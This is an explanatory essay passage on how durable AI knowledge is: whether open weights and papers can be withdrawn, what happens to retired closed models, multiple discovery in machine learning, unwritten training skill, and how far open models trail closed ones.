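The estimate for fifty years depends most on the assumption that all chip production stops. If factories went on making ordinary chips for cars and phones, their engineers would keep much of the skill, and their suppliers would stay in business. Rebuilding would therefore take much less time after a government ban on AI chips alone than after a collapse of the whole industry.

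## Can published research and open weights be withdrawn?

The estimates for a halt assumed that nobody would destroy any files. Someone who wanted AI know-how to be forgotten would have to destroy a great many, because people all over the world have copied the best-known papers and open-weight models. Obscure models and the leading laboratories' private work are stored in far fewer places, so they would be easier to lose.

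### What happens to weights after their release

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. The NTIA, which advises the American president on telecommunications, explains that a website such as Hugging Face can remove its own copy, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it and pass it on. In December 2023 the French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others. No central server has to hold the file, so there is no single site to close down.

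Many people change the weights before passing them on. They can store each weight less precisely (quantisation). Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size, usually with a small loss of quality. They can also train the model further on new examples (fine-tuning) or merge it with other models. The NTIA notes that such changes typically take much less skill, money and compute than training a new model, and that fine-tuning can remove a developer's safeguards.

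People can download, compress and modify open weights within days. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 117,000 downloads for V4.1 Flash, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had last updated eleven days earlier. Another group's compressed version already had 1.38 million downloads, and two other uploaders offered versions they advertised as free of the model's restrictions.

Meta announced its first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then anyone could get the files. Within another week or so, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran a compressed version of the model on an Apple laptop. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who wanted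 it.

Developers have also failed to withdraw their own models after release. In April 2024 a Microsoft team took down its model WizardLM-2 about a day after publishing it, because the team had missed a required test for toxic output, but users reposted their copies. That August the company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, and other people posted replacements. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that one of these replacements was second only to DeepSeek-R1 in downloads among all models added to Hugging Face over the following year.

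Leaked weights can also be merged into other models, and deleting the leaked file doesn't change those models. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) quotes the maker of OrangeMix, a set of image models, who acknowledged that many of the models merged into it used leaked weights.

Governments have more influence over how people use the largest models. The NTIA points out that these are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose owners would find it much harder to ignore a legal order than an anonymous person with a hard disk would. Enough pressure might make people abandon a model, but its weights would still exist.

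### How many copies there are

By 2025 Hugging Face had more than 2 million models. Longpre and colleagues counted 1.7 billion downloads, though they give 2.2 billion in their abstract, counting at most one download per user per model per day. By late October 2026 the site listed 3,192,960 models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers only about 1,500 leading language models, which had been downloaded 2.04 billion times by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier.

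Nobody knows how many separate copies still exist. Testing software often fetches the same small model repeatedly, which inflates download counts. The counts also exclude some copies, because a company can download a model once and copy it to all its machines, and some people get models from other sites.

Downloads are also very unevenly spread. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article from the Chinese business outlet 华尔街见闻, gives Hugging Face's figures for mid-2026. About 86 percent of the models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times since they first appeared, while 1.5 percent accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads. Among models of known size, those with more than 100 billion weights, which include most of the strongest, received only 1 percent of downloads. That is probably still enough to preserve them, since a model could survive with a few hundred copies in different countries.

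Adapted versions preserve much of a model as well. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces 146 descendants of one IBM model over five generations. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 113,000 descendants by March 2026, according to Hugging Face (2026). If every original Qwen file disappeared, a compressed copy would still do most of what the original did, though nobody could recover the exact weights from it.

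Obscure models are easier to lose, because Hugging Face may have the only copy. 钛媒体's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that Nvidia was buying the site for $12.9 billion. A new owner could not recall the popular models, but it could erase most of the models on the site if it stopped storing rarely used files for free.

### Models that people stop using

People usually lose interest in an open model long before anyone deletes it. Choksi and colleagues collected the comments and proposed changes on 1.1 million Hugging Face models between 2022 and 2024. More than nine in ten models had none. Activity on a model lasted 43 days on average before people moved on to newer releases. Owners had little reason to improve an old model when they could use the same compute to train a better one.

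Comments are a poor measure of use, though, because someone who has a model working has no reason to keep discussing it. Longpre and colleagues found that models from before 2023 still received a disproportionate number of downloads, which they attributed mostly to outdated software that loads the models automatically without doing anything useful with them.

An open model can fall out of use without being lost, but it could go missing, as ELIZA's original code did, if everyone assumes that somebody else has kept the file.

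### Closed models after retirement

The public can lose a closed model overnight, because users never had the file. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined how much this affects research on language technology. Of the 74,029 papers they reviewed, 20,575 had used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. About a third of these had used at least one model that its provider had shut down by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, or nearly 7 percent of the 20,575, every closed model they had used from these three companies was gone. Some of those papers may also have used open models, so parts of their experiments might still be repeatable.

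Researchers have lost official access to the retired models, but the companies may well still have the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to the number it offers, whereas storing their weights costs very little.

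A retired model can return or remain available to some users. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service (Anthropic, *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, it continued to offer the model to software developers (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

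Anthropic's promise to preserve its model weights would end with the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called this a remaining risk and suggested that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights. In an ordinary bankruptcy, a buyer would probably want the weights because they would be valuable. A government order to destroy them would be more dangerous, because a closed model may have only a few copies, all controlled by people who would have to obey.

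Restoring the weights would not always be enough to repeat an old experiment. Dong and colleagues found that only 14 percent of mentions of closed models gave the exact version. Otherwise, a reader might know that the researchers used "GPT-4" but not which of several versions. The missing version is a small example of Collins's relational knowledge, since the researchers could easily have written it down.

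### What the weights leave out

Someone with a model's weights knows its basic design, because running the model requires knowing how many layers it has and how they connect. But the weights do not contain the training data or show the order in which the developer used it. They also don't include a record of failed experiments, which could save a new team a lot of time and money.

Choksi and colleagues distinguish the freedom to use a model from the information needed to recreate it. For example, anyone may use Whisper-large-v2, OpenAI's speech recognition model, even commercially, but OpenAI has not released its training data or training code. When OpenAI released two open-weight language models in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company was still withholding the data and methods behind its most advanced models.

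Developers now commonly release models without disclosing their training data. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. The Open Source Initiative, which sets a widely used standard for open software, asks AI developers to describe their data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) met that requirement.

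A few developers publish nearly everything. The American research institute Ai2 has released the data and code for its OLMo models along with the weights, and a Swiss public consortium has done the same for a national model. These models are weaker than the leading ones, but they are useful, and the complete recipe for building them is already public.

A group that had only the weights would still be better off than the Oak Ridge staff were with their old Fogbank, because it could copy the weights without limit and use them as a starting point. According to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), most American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Their makers did not need the Chinese companies' full recipes. But engineers who adapt a model get less practice in training one from scratch.

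### Attempts to withdraw published science

Papers are much smaller than weights and even harder to recall. arXiv, the preprint server most AI researchers use, keeps earlier versions of a paper available after its authors withdraw it. Governments and scientists have tried several times to restrict other kinds of research, with more success before publication than after.

Early in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish work on nuclear chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. From 1940 American physicists agreed to hold back papers on fission, some of which did not appear until after the war. This kept useful details from other countries, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the American papers had stopped and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start work on a bomb.

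In 1979 the American government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had put it together from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article in March, but the government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the magazine published the article in November.

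Starting in 1999, American agencies also tried to take documents back, removing more than 55,000 declassified pages from the open shelves of the National Archives. The historian Matthew Aid discovered the removals when he noticed that documents he had copied years earlier were missing. Researchers who had not made copies lost access, but the agencies could not take back the copies Aid already had.

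In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. That August two graduate students at Brown University announced that they had trained their own version with about $50,000 worth of computing, and OpenAI released the original in November. Besides the paper, the students had smaller versions that OpenAI had already released and code they could adapt from another research group. Withholding the weights delayed replication by about six months, and the published material made a longer delay hard to achieve.

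### What the leading laboratories no longer publish

Companies can keep a method secret much more easily if they never publish it. In 2020, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's number of weights and layers and the mixture of data used to train it. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left all of this out, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategically important. Chinese companies have generally been more open about methods. DeepSeek described in some detail how it trained R1, though it did not release the training data.

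Recent ideas are now much easier to lose than older ones such as the transformer. A training method that one laboratory discovered this year might exist only in that laboratory's code and notes and in the memories of the people who worked on it.

For now, such a loss would not set the field back far. Mozilla estimates that open models match closed ones about four months later, so other developers must be finding the same methods or good enough substitutes, or learning from the closed models' outputs. But they can do this only while they are still working and have a leading model to match. If all laboratories stopped at once, their unpublished methods would last only as long as somebody kept the private files or remembered what was in them.

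## Would lost machine learning ideas be discovered again?

If a laboratory lost the files for an unpublished method and the people who knew it, someone else might still think of it. Schell relied on this kind of rediscovery when he argued that lost physics would return. Sociologists have collected examples of it for more than a century, and there are several in machine learning.

### The theory of multiple discovery

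In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. For example, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas thought an invention tends to follow once its ingredients exist. They suggested that the steamboat was inevitable once there were boats and steam engines.

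The sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, proposing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples and that a discovery made only once needs explaining. He thought other scientists were often close behind and gave up when they saw the result in print. Merton (1963) added that lawyers, engineers, anthropologists, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all noticed the pattern.

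One of Merton's examples is close to a real case of lost knowledge. The eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish left many of his results unpublished, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that other people made the same discoveries after his death without knowing of his work. Cavendish had found the law of electrical resistance by 1781. Georg Ohm published his rediscovery of it in 1827, almost half a century later.

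### How often would everyone miss an idea?

The psychologist Dean Simonton treated multiple discovery as a matter of chance. Suppose 100 teams each have a 1 percent chance of finding an idea in the next ten years. On average one team will find it, but the chance that all of them miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. More generally, if people find an idea *m* times on average in some period, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that exactly *k* of them find it:

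*P*(*k*) = *m*ᵏ*e*⁻ᵐ / *k*!

If the number of times people independently discover an idea follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m*, the chance that nobody finds it is *e*⁻ᵐ. When *m* is 1, people miss about 37 percent of ideas, find 37 percent once and find 26 percent more than once. When *m* is 3, they miss about 5 percent.

Merton's data fit this quite well, except for multiples with five or more discoverers. Of his 264 multiples, 179 had exactly two discoverers, and the model with *m* = 1 predicts 184. But 17 had five or more, where the model predicts about four. The 37 percent is inferred from the shape of the distribution, because nobody can count the ideas that no one had.

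The model is still useful for thinking about rebuild time, because *m* depends on how many people are looking and for how long. Suppose *m* is 3 per decade for an idea, and the field then loses nine-tenths of its researchers. If the remaining researchers search no better than before, *m* falls to 0.3, and the chance of missing the idea for a whole decade rises from 5 percent to 74 percent. They would need to search for a century to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 percent.

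A training recipe also needs many ideas at once. If it needed ten, each with *m* = 3 and each independent of the others, the chance of finding them all within the decade would be about 60 percent. With *m* = 1, it would be about 1 percent. These figures are too pessimistic in one way, since a group could replace some of the original ten ideas with others that work.

### The discoverers usually knew the same things

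Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, which is good evidence that it was within reach of seventeenth-century mathematicians. But both had studied Descartes's geometry, so we can infer very little from their example about what they would have done without Descartes and everyone before him. The steamboat example has the same limitation, because its inventors first needed a boat and an engine.

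This seems to me a serious objection, and history offers a rough test of it.

 

People in the Americas developed farming and writing without contact with Eurasia, so some inventions recur without shared foundations. But writing appeared there more than 2,000 years later than in Mesopotamia, and nobody in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans arrived.

How likely a lost AI idea is to be rediscovered depends on how much else was lost with it. If one company lost a training trick it discovered last year, thousands of researchers elsewhere would still have the papers, code and chips that led to it. If people lost the whole literature of machine learning, past cases of researchers independently making the same discovery would be a much poorer guide to whether the ideas would return.

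### Four cases from machine learning

**Backpropagation** is a method for calculating which way to adjust each weight in a neural network during training. It works backwards through the network from the error in the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed. Control engineers were using related calculations by the early 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in a master's thesis in Helsinki in 1970, as a way to track rounding errors, without mentioning neural networks. Paul Werbos developed it in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard. David Parker filed an invention report on it at Stanford in 1982, and Yann LeCun published a related procedure in French in 1985. It became widely known only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on it in *Nature*.

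The people who discovered backpropagation worked in different fields and countries, and most did not know of the earlier versions. It is the best of the four cases for judging what would happen to a forgotten idea, because most researchers in the field worked as if it had never been discovered. They recovered it within about fifteen years. The discoverers all needed calculus and computers, but those would survive almost any loss that affected only AI.

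**The variational autoencoder** is a model that learns to compress data into a few random variables and then generate similar data from them. Backpropagation cannot pass through a random draw, so the model computes the random value as *z* = μ + σε, where ε is noise from a fixed source and the network learns μ and σ. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted their paper on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind posted theirs less than four weeks later, on 16 January 2014. Kingma and Welling later acknowledged that the DeepMind team had worked independently.

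**The Gumbel-softmax, or Concrete, distribution** handles random choices between separate options, such as words, where that solution does not work. It replaces the choice with a weighted mixture of all the options, which gets closer to a definite choice as a setting called the temperature falls. Chris Maddison, Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh posted the idea on 2 November 2016, and Eric Jang, Shixiang Gu and Ben Poole posted it the next day. Jang's team credited the other team with discovering it independently. Both teams were submitting to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which had its deadline that week, and this partly explains the one-day gap.

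**Speculative decoding** makes a language model faster. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The rule for accepting or rejecting each token leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google posted the method on 30 November 2022, and Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind posted essentially the same one on 2 February 2023. Leviathan's team described the DeepMind version as independent. This is weaker evidence of rediscovery than the other cases, because the first paper had already been public for nine weeks and other Google researchers had published a simpler draft-and-check method in 2018.

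Researchers at Google or DeepMind were involved in all three recent cases. The teams may not have copied one another, but they had read the same papers, used similar tools and often knew the same people. The cases are also hand-picked. Researchers remember striking coincidences, but nobody keeps a list of the ideas that only one team had.

### Counting multiples with citations

Two recent studies tried to avoid hand-picking by searching large collections of papers. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, started from a measure of how far a paper displaces the work it builds on:

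*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ)

Here *N*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *N*ⱼ is the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ is the number that cite only the references. A high *D* means that later researchers cite the new paper instead of its references. The team selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a *D* above 0.2. If several of these had the same most-cited reference, the team treated them as multiple discoveries. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately reformulated Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematics in the 1930s.

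The number of discoverers did not follow a Poisson distribution, because a few ideas had far more discoverers than that distribution predicts. The same long tail appeared in Merton's cases, in 1,434 cases collected by Simonton, and in 880 cases from a database of protein structures. Li and colleagues concluded that Merton was right that breakthroughs are inevitable, although his mathematics was wrong.

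The second half of that conclusion does not follow from the long tail. If some ideas are much easier to find than others, people will miss more ideas than the simple model predicts. Suppose *m* is 0.1 for half of all ideas and 1.9 for the other half. The average is still 1, but people would miss about 53 percent of ideas instead of 37 percent.

The method also cannot answer the objection about shared knowledge, because it counts papers as multiples only if they share their most important source. Citations cannot show that two groups worked separately, either. For example, the study counts the double helix as a multiple, crediting it to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as well as to James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data, so this was not an independent discovery.

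In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) reached a very different result for machine learning. The study examined 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025 and concluded that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in this field than in physics.

Huang used a program that turns each paper's place in the citation network into a list of numbers, so that papers later researchers use in similar ways get similar numbers. The program found 483,809 pairs of papers from the same year with very similar numbers. Huang then removed pairs that shared an author, pairs in which either paper had fewer than three citations from other ICLR papers, and pairs in which either paper fell outside the recognised topics. Only four of the remaining 162 pairs contained two papers on the same topic.

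The comparison with physics comes from *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), in which Kim, Kojaku and Ahn developed the method. They searched the journals of the American Physical Society and checked 80 heavily cited candidate papers by hand. They classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries, of which 34 were independent. In the other 30, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers.

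A ratio of ten is hard to get from these figures, and Huang does not show the calculation. The physics figure describes a few dozen of the most-cited candidates, whereas the ICLR figures cover papers with as few as three citations. The two studies also confirmed their cases in nearly opposite ways. Kim and colleagues recognised independent discoveries because the authors mentioned each other, while Huang's final check rejected any pair in which one paper cited the other. The two papers that reported the discovery of the J/ψ particle in 1974 cite each other, so they would fail that check. So would the Gumbel-softmax and Concrete papers, both at ICLR in 2017.

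The check may also accept pairs that are not duplicates. Among the 80 most similar pairs, only one whose papers shared a topic passed. It matched a paper on how robots learn measurements for fitting objects together with a benchmark for safe robot hands. Judging by their titles, these are not the same discovery.

Even if duplicate discoveries really are rarer in AI, that would not make lost ideas harder to recover. Huang mainly attributes the rarity to researchers posting preprints months before a conference, so a team about to make the same discovery reads the other team's paper and cites it instead. Huang also suggests that topics change so fast that one paper soon becomes the standard reference, and that some papers look alike only because they use the same benchmark. If preprints are the main reason, then, as Merton thought, other researchers were close to the same discovery and stopped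 early, which they would have no preprint to make them do if the idea were lost.

### Two AI systems make the same discovery

In October 2026, AI systems at two companies separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture in computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method of solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2^(*cn*) time, where *c* is some fixed positive number. Each extra variable would then multiply the work by at least a constant factor.

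OpenAI announced on 26 October that its AI had found a faster method for solving 3-SAT. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in the method's running time grows in proportion to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is slower than any fixed multiple of *n*. The next day Anthropic posted *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which credits an internal Claude model. Both methods also count the solutions, and both companies provided computer-checkable proofs in the language Lean.

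Anthropic published second, so the dates alone do not rule out copying, but Самойлова (2026) reports in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that the two companies' models refuted the exponential time hypothesis independently. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, but they already knew the result, so their proofs do not count as further discoveries.

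Nobody had refuted the hypothesis for 27 years, and then two AI systems did so in the same month. In terms of Simonton's model, AI systems had sharply raised *m*, partly because they can make a great many attempts. Such systems already do some AI research, which is encouraging for anyone who still has them and hopes to recover a lost idea.

However, the two systems probably had more in common than Newton and Leibniz did. Their developers train them in similar ways on much of the same published mathematics, and Anthropic's paper lists 92 references. Both companies were also using their models to work on famous open problems that autumn. The case is good evidence that AI systems can find what follows from a large surviving literature, but it tells us almost nothing about what they could do without one.

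Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. The proof checker Lean can confirm a proof on an ordinary computer, but a training method may look promising in a small model and fail in a large one. A group with capable AI systems and few chips might rediscover a lost method quite quickly but be unable to tell it from dozens of others that do not work.

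## How much of building a leading AI model is unwritten skill?

Anyone who recovers a lost training method still has to make it work in a full-sized run, and research papers rarely explain how. In a lecture abstract, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall says that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper". A few teams have also published their working notes, so outsiders can see some of those decisions.

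### Choosing data and trusting small tests

The most detailed account is Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company trained SmolLM3. The model has only 3 billion weights, but training it used 384 H100 chips for nearly a month and took about two-thirds as many calculations as training GPT-3.

The team first had to choose the training data, and its members' intuitions were not much help. Scientific papers, which seem like ideal material, can make a small model worse because their style is so narrow. An earlier study had recommended that a quarter of the data be computer code, on the grounds that code improves other abilities too. When the team tried this, scores on English tests fell, so it cut the share to 10 percent. It tried five ways of dividing the English text between its two main collections of web pages and chose an even split. Some programs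 choose such proportions automatically, but the ones the team had used on past projects mostly increased the share of whatever data was most plentiful, and they did no better than careful trial and error.

Anyone can copy the final proportions from the guide. Knowing which proportions to try for a different model is harder to write down.

Engineers also have to judge which results from small test runs will hold in the full-sized run. The SmolLM3 team compared three optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights. On a model with 1 billion weights, two newer optimisers reached a lower error than the standard one. On a model with 3 billion, training with the newer optimisers broke down more often, and the team went back to the standard one. It later suspected that a bug had caused the breakdowns but never confirmed this.

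Other problems appeared only in the full run. Within hours, training slowed sharply. The storage system was moving some of the data to slower disks, but fixing that did not solve the problem. The program that fed data to the chips was also building an index that grew with the planned length of the run, and the index had been too small to matter in short tests. The team switched to the program it had used for its previous model, and the model's error then began to fluctuate. Team members had seen something similar a few years before and guessed correctly that the data needed more thorough shuffling.

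They then trained for two days, and the error fell as it should. But after about a trillion tokens the model was scoring worse on tests than its predecessor had at the same stage, even though the predecessor was little more than half the size. The new model did not fit in one chip's memory, so the team had split each layer between two chips. Both chips had used the same random seed, the number that determines the starting weights, so the two halves began with related values when they should have been independent. The team found the fault within a day because it had already tested nearly everything else and had kept the old model's scores for comparison. It then corrected the fault and restarted training.

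### Rescuing a run that goes wrong

Meta's attempt to match GPT-3 was much rougher. Its engineers trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, on 992 chips between November 2021 and January 2022. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that the error sometimes shot upwards and did not come back down. The engineers then returned to a copy saved before the trouble began, made smaller adjustments to the weights and tried again. They learned which copy to use by watching two internal measurements that tended to go wrong at the same time as the error.

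They also tried switching to a simpler optimiser mid-run, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting one of the two measurements sometimes rescued the run.

Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts over two months of the training run, and the engineers took more than 100 computers out of service. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that they worked in shifts and kept a log, which Meta published along with its other notes. *OPT-175B*, a short technical note on the 114-page log, estimates that the run was making progress only 52 to 59 percent of the time. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because the estimate assumes that the chips worked at their best recorded speed whenever they were on.

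Keeping the chips in sync is difficult because they all wait for the slowest. In one of Hugging Face's tests on 16 computers, a single overheating chip cut the speed at which the machines could share results from 350 gigabytes a second to 100.

Engineers have since automated much of this work. sam.onl (2026), a talk on large training runs, counts 419 failures in Meta's 54-day run for Llama 3, roughly one every three hours. Software handled 99 percent of the recoveries, whereas people had carried out about a third of the restarts for OPT-175B. Within about three years, software that others could run was doing most of a job that had needed an engineer on call, much as the DNA-copying machine took over work that had needed unusually skilled technicians.

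### What a guide can and cannot pass on

Much of this was what Collins calls relational knowledge, meaning knowledge that people had not yet written down. Telling someone to give each chip a different seed is as easy as it would have been to tell the Iranian technicians to wear gloves. The fix takes a few lines of code, and people who use the corrected program benefit even if they have never heard of the fault.

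The guides have also begun to reach people outside AI companies. In August 2026 Argonne National Laboratory (2026) taught a course for supercomputer users who might never have trained a language model. It offered advice from runs on the laboratory's own machines, including how to save progress and restart automatically after a failure. Weapons designers could share their experience only with colleagues who had clearances, and the one who tried to put it all in a textbook gave up. AI engineers face fewer obstacles to sharing theirs, partly because their computers already record most of the settings and measurements.

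However, a guide to past faults helps less with new ones. Hugging Face calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and says each new run surprises even people who have trained a dozen models. It expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. It also acknowledges that nobody fully understands why large runs become unstable, so an engineer facing a new kind of instability has remedies to try but no reliable way to choose among them.

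The published accounts also cover the easier cases. SmolLM3 is far smaller than a frontier model, and OPT-175B is nearly five years old. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the work on the leading closed models still depends on a few people's judgement.

The judgement a team needs also depends on how exact its choices have to be. The playbook reports that for a given model size and amount of compute, performance stays about the same over a wide range of settings, so approximate choices are often good enough, as they were for the electrodes in Collins's lasers. According to the playbook, two or three people with enough compute could now carry out the main training of a model like Llama 3. Experienced practitioners wrote it, though, and they probably underestimate what they know.

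### How quickly other teams have caught up

If unwritten skill were a large obstacle, even capable teams would need a long time to reproduce a model without its makers' help. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities in 2022, examined this question by studying GPT-3 and eight similar models. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 was Meta's, 23 months after the paper. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, had also tried but got no further than a model with 20 billion weights.

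For most of the 23 months, Meta was not yet trying. Cottier estimated that the project took 78 days with a core team of 11 people, compared with 92 days and 25 people for GPT-3. He thought the main obstacle for most groups was the cost of compute, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right experience. DeepMind and Google already had the compute and the people, but they had been slower to see how useful such a model would be, which is a matter of knowing what is feasible.

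Cottier also tried to work out how far money can replace skill. In his model, the compute for a project costs

*B* = *pQ* × *DK* / *U*

Here *Q* is the number of calculations in the final run, and *p* is the normal rental price per calculation when the chips run at full speed. *D* is the fraction of that price the team pays. *K* is the project's total computing divided by that of the final run, so it rises with every failed attempt. *U* is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the team achieves.

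For GPT-3 on the chips of 2022, *pQ* was about $0.8 million. A top laboratory might manage *K* = 2 and *U* = 0.5 and pay 30 percent of the rental price because it owned its chips, for a total of about $1 million. A less experienced team might have *K* = 5, *U* = 0.3 and *D* = 0.63, and would spend nearly $9 million. Part of that difference comes from owning chips, but the less experienced team would also need about four times as much compute. Cottier called the cost model flawed because it is so simple, and the inputs are guesses. Still, it suggests that a rich organisation could afford the extra cost of inexperience, provided it has some experience to start with. Rethink Priorities estimates that a team with a budget of about $10 million would need at least four people with a combined two years' experience of training large language models.

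With AlphaFold 2, the followers had much less to go on. In late 2020 DeepMind announced this program, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but at first described it only in outline. Academics led by David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington built their own version, RoseTTAFold, and published it seven months later, on the same day as DeepMind's full paper. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts their program's average accuracy at 80.3 percent, a figure read off a graph, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. The academics had therefore reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy without knowing its detailed design or training methods. Either the missing details or the difference in compute could explain the remaining gap.

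The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 spread faster still. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later, on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the followers were further behind than these dates suggest.

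### Measuring the gap between open and closed models

The distance between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones gives a more continuous record. Epoch AI measures it with its Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. The index gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *d*, and a steepness, *a*, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark will be about

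1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *d*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. A program finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores, and Epoch AI then rescales them so that GPT-5 is at 150.

Epoch AI estimated that from January to late May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random selections of the scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

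That rule is generous, and the average gap grows to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher. Open models were also 8 points behind, which suggests a similar lag of about seven months, because Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Several other groups have measured the gap with different tests. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), by the maintainers of the WeirdML benchmark, compares results on 17 benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, tests hacking skills using 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, a leading open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate October estimate for cyber capabilities.

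| Measured by | What they compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall index | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 |
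| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 |

Open models do worse when the questions are private, probably because their developers train more heavily on the kinds of questions in public tests, so the real gap is likely nearer the upper figures. But people who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the scores.

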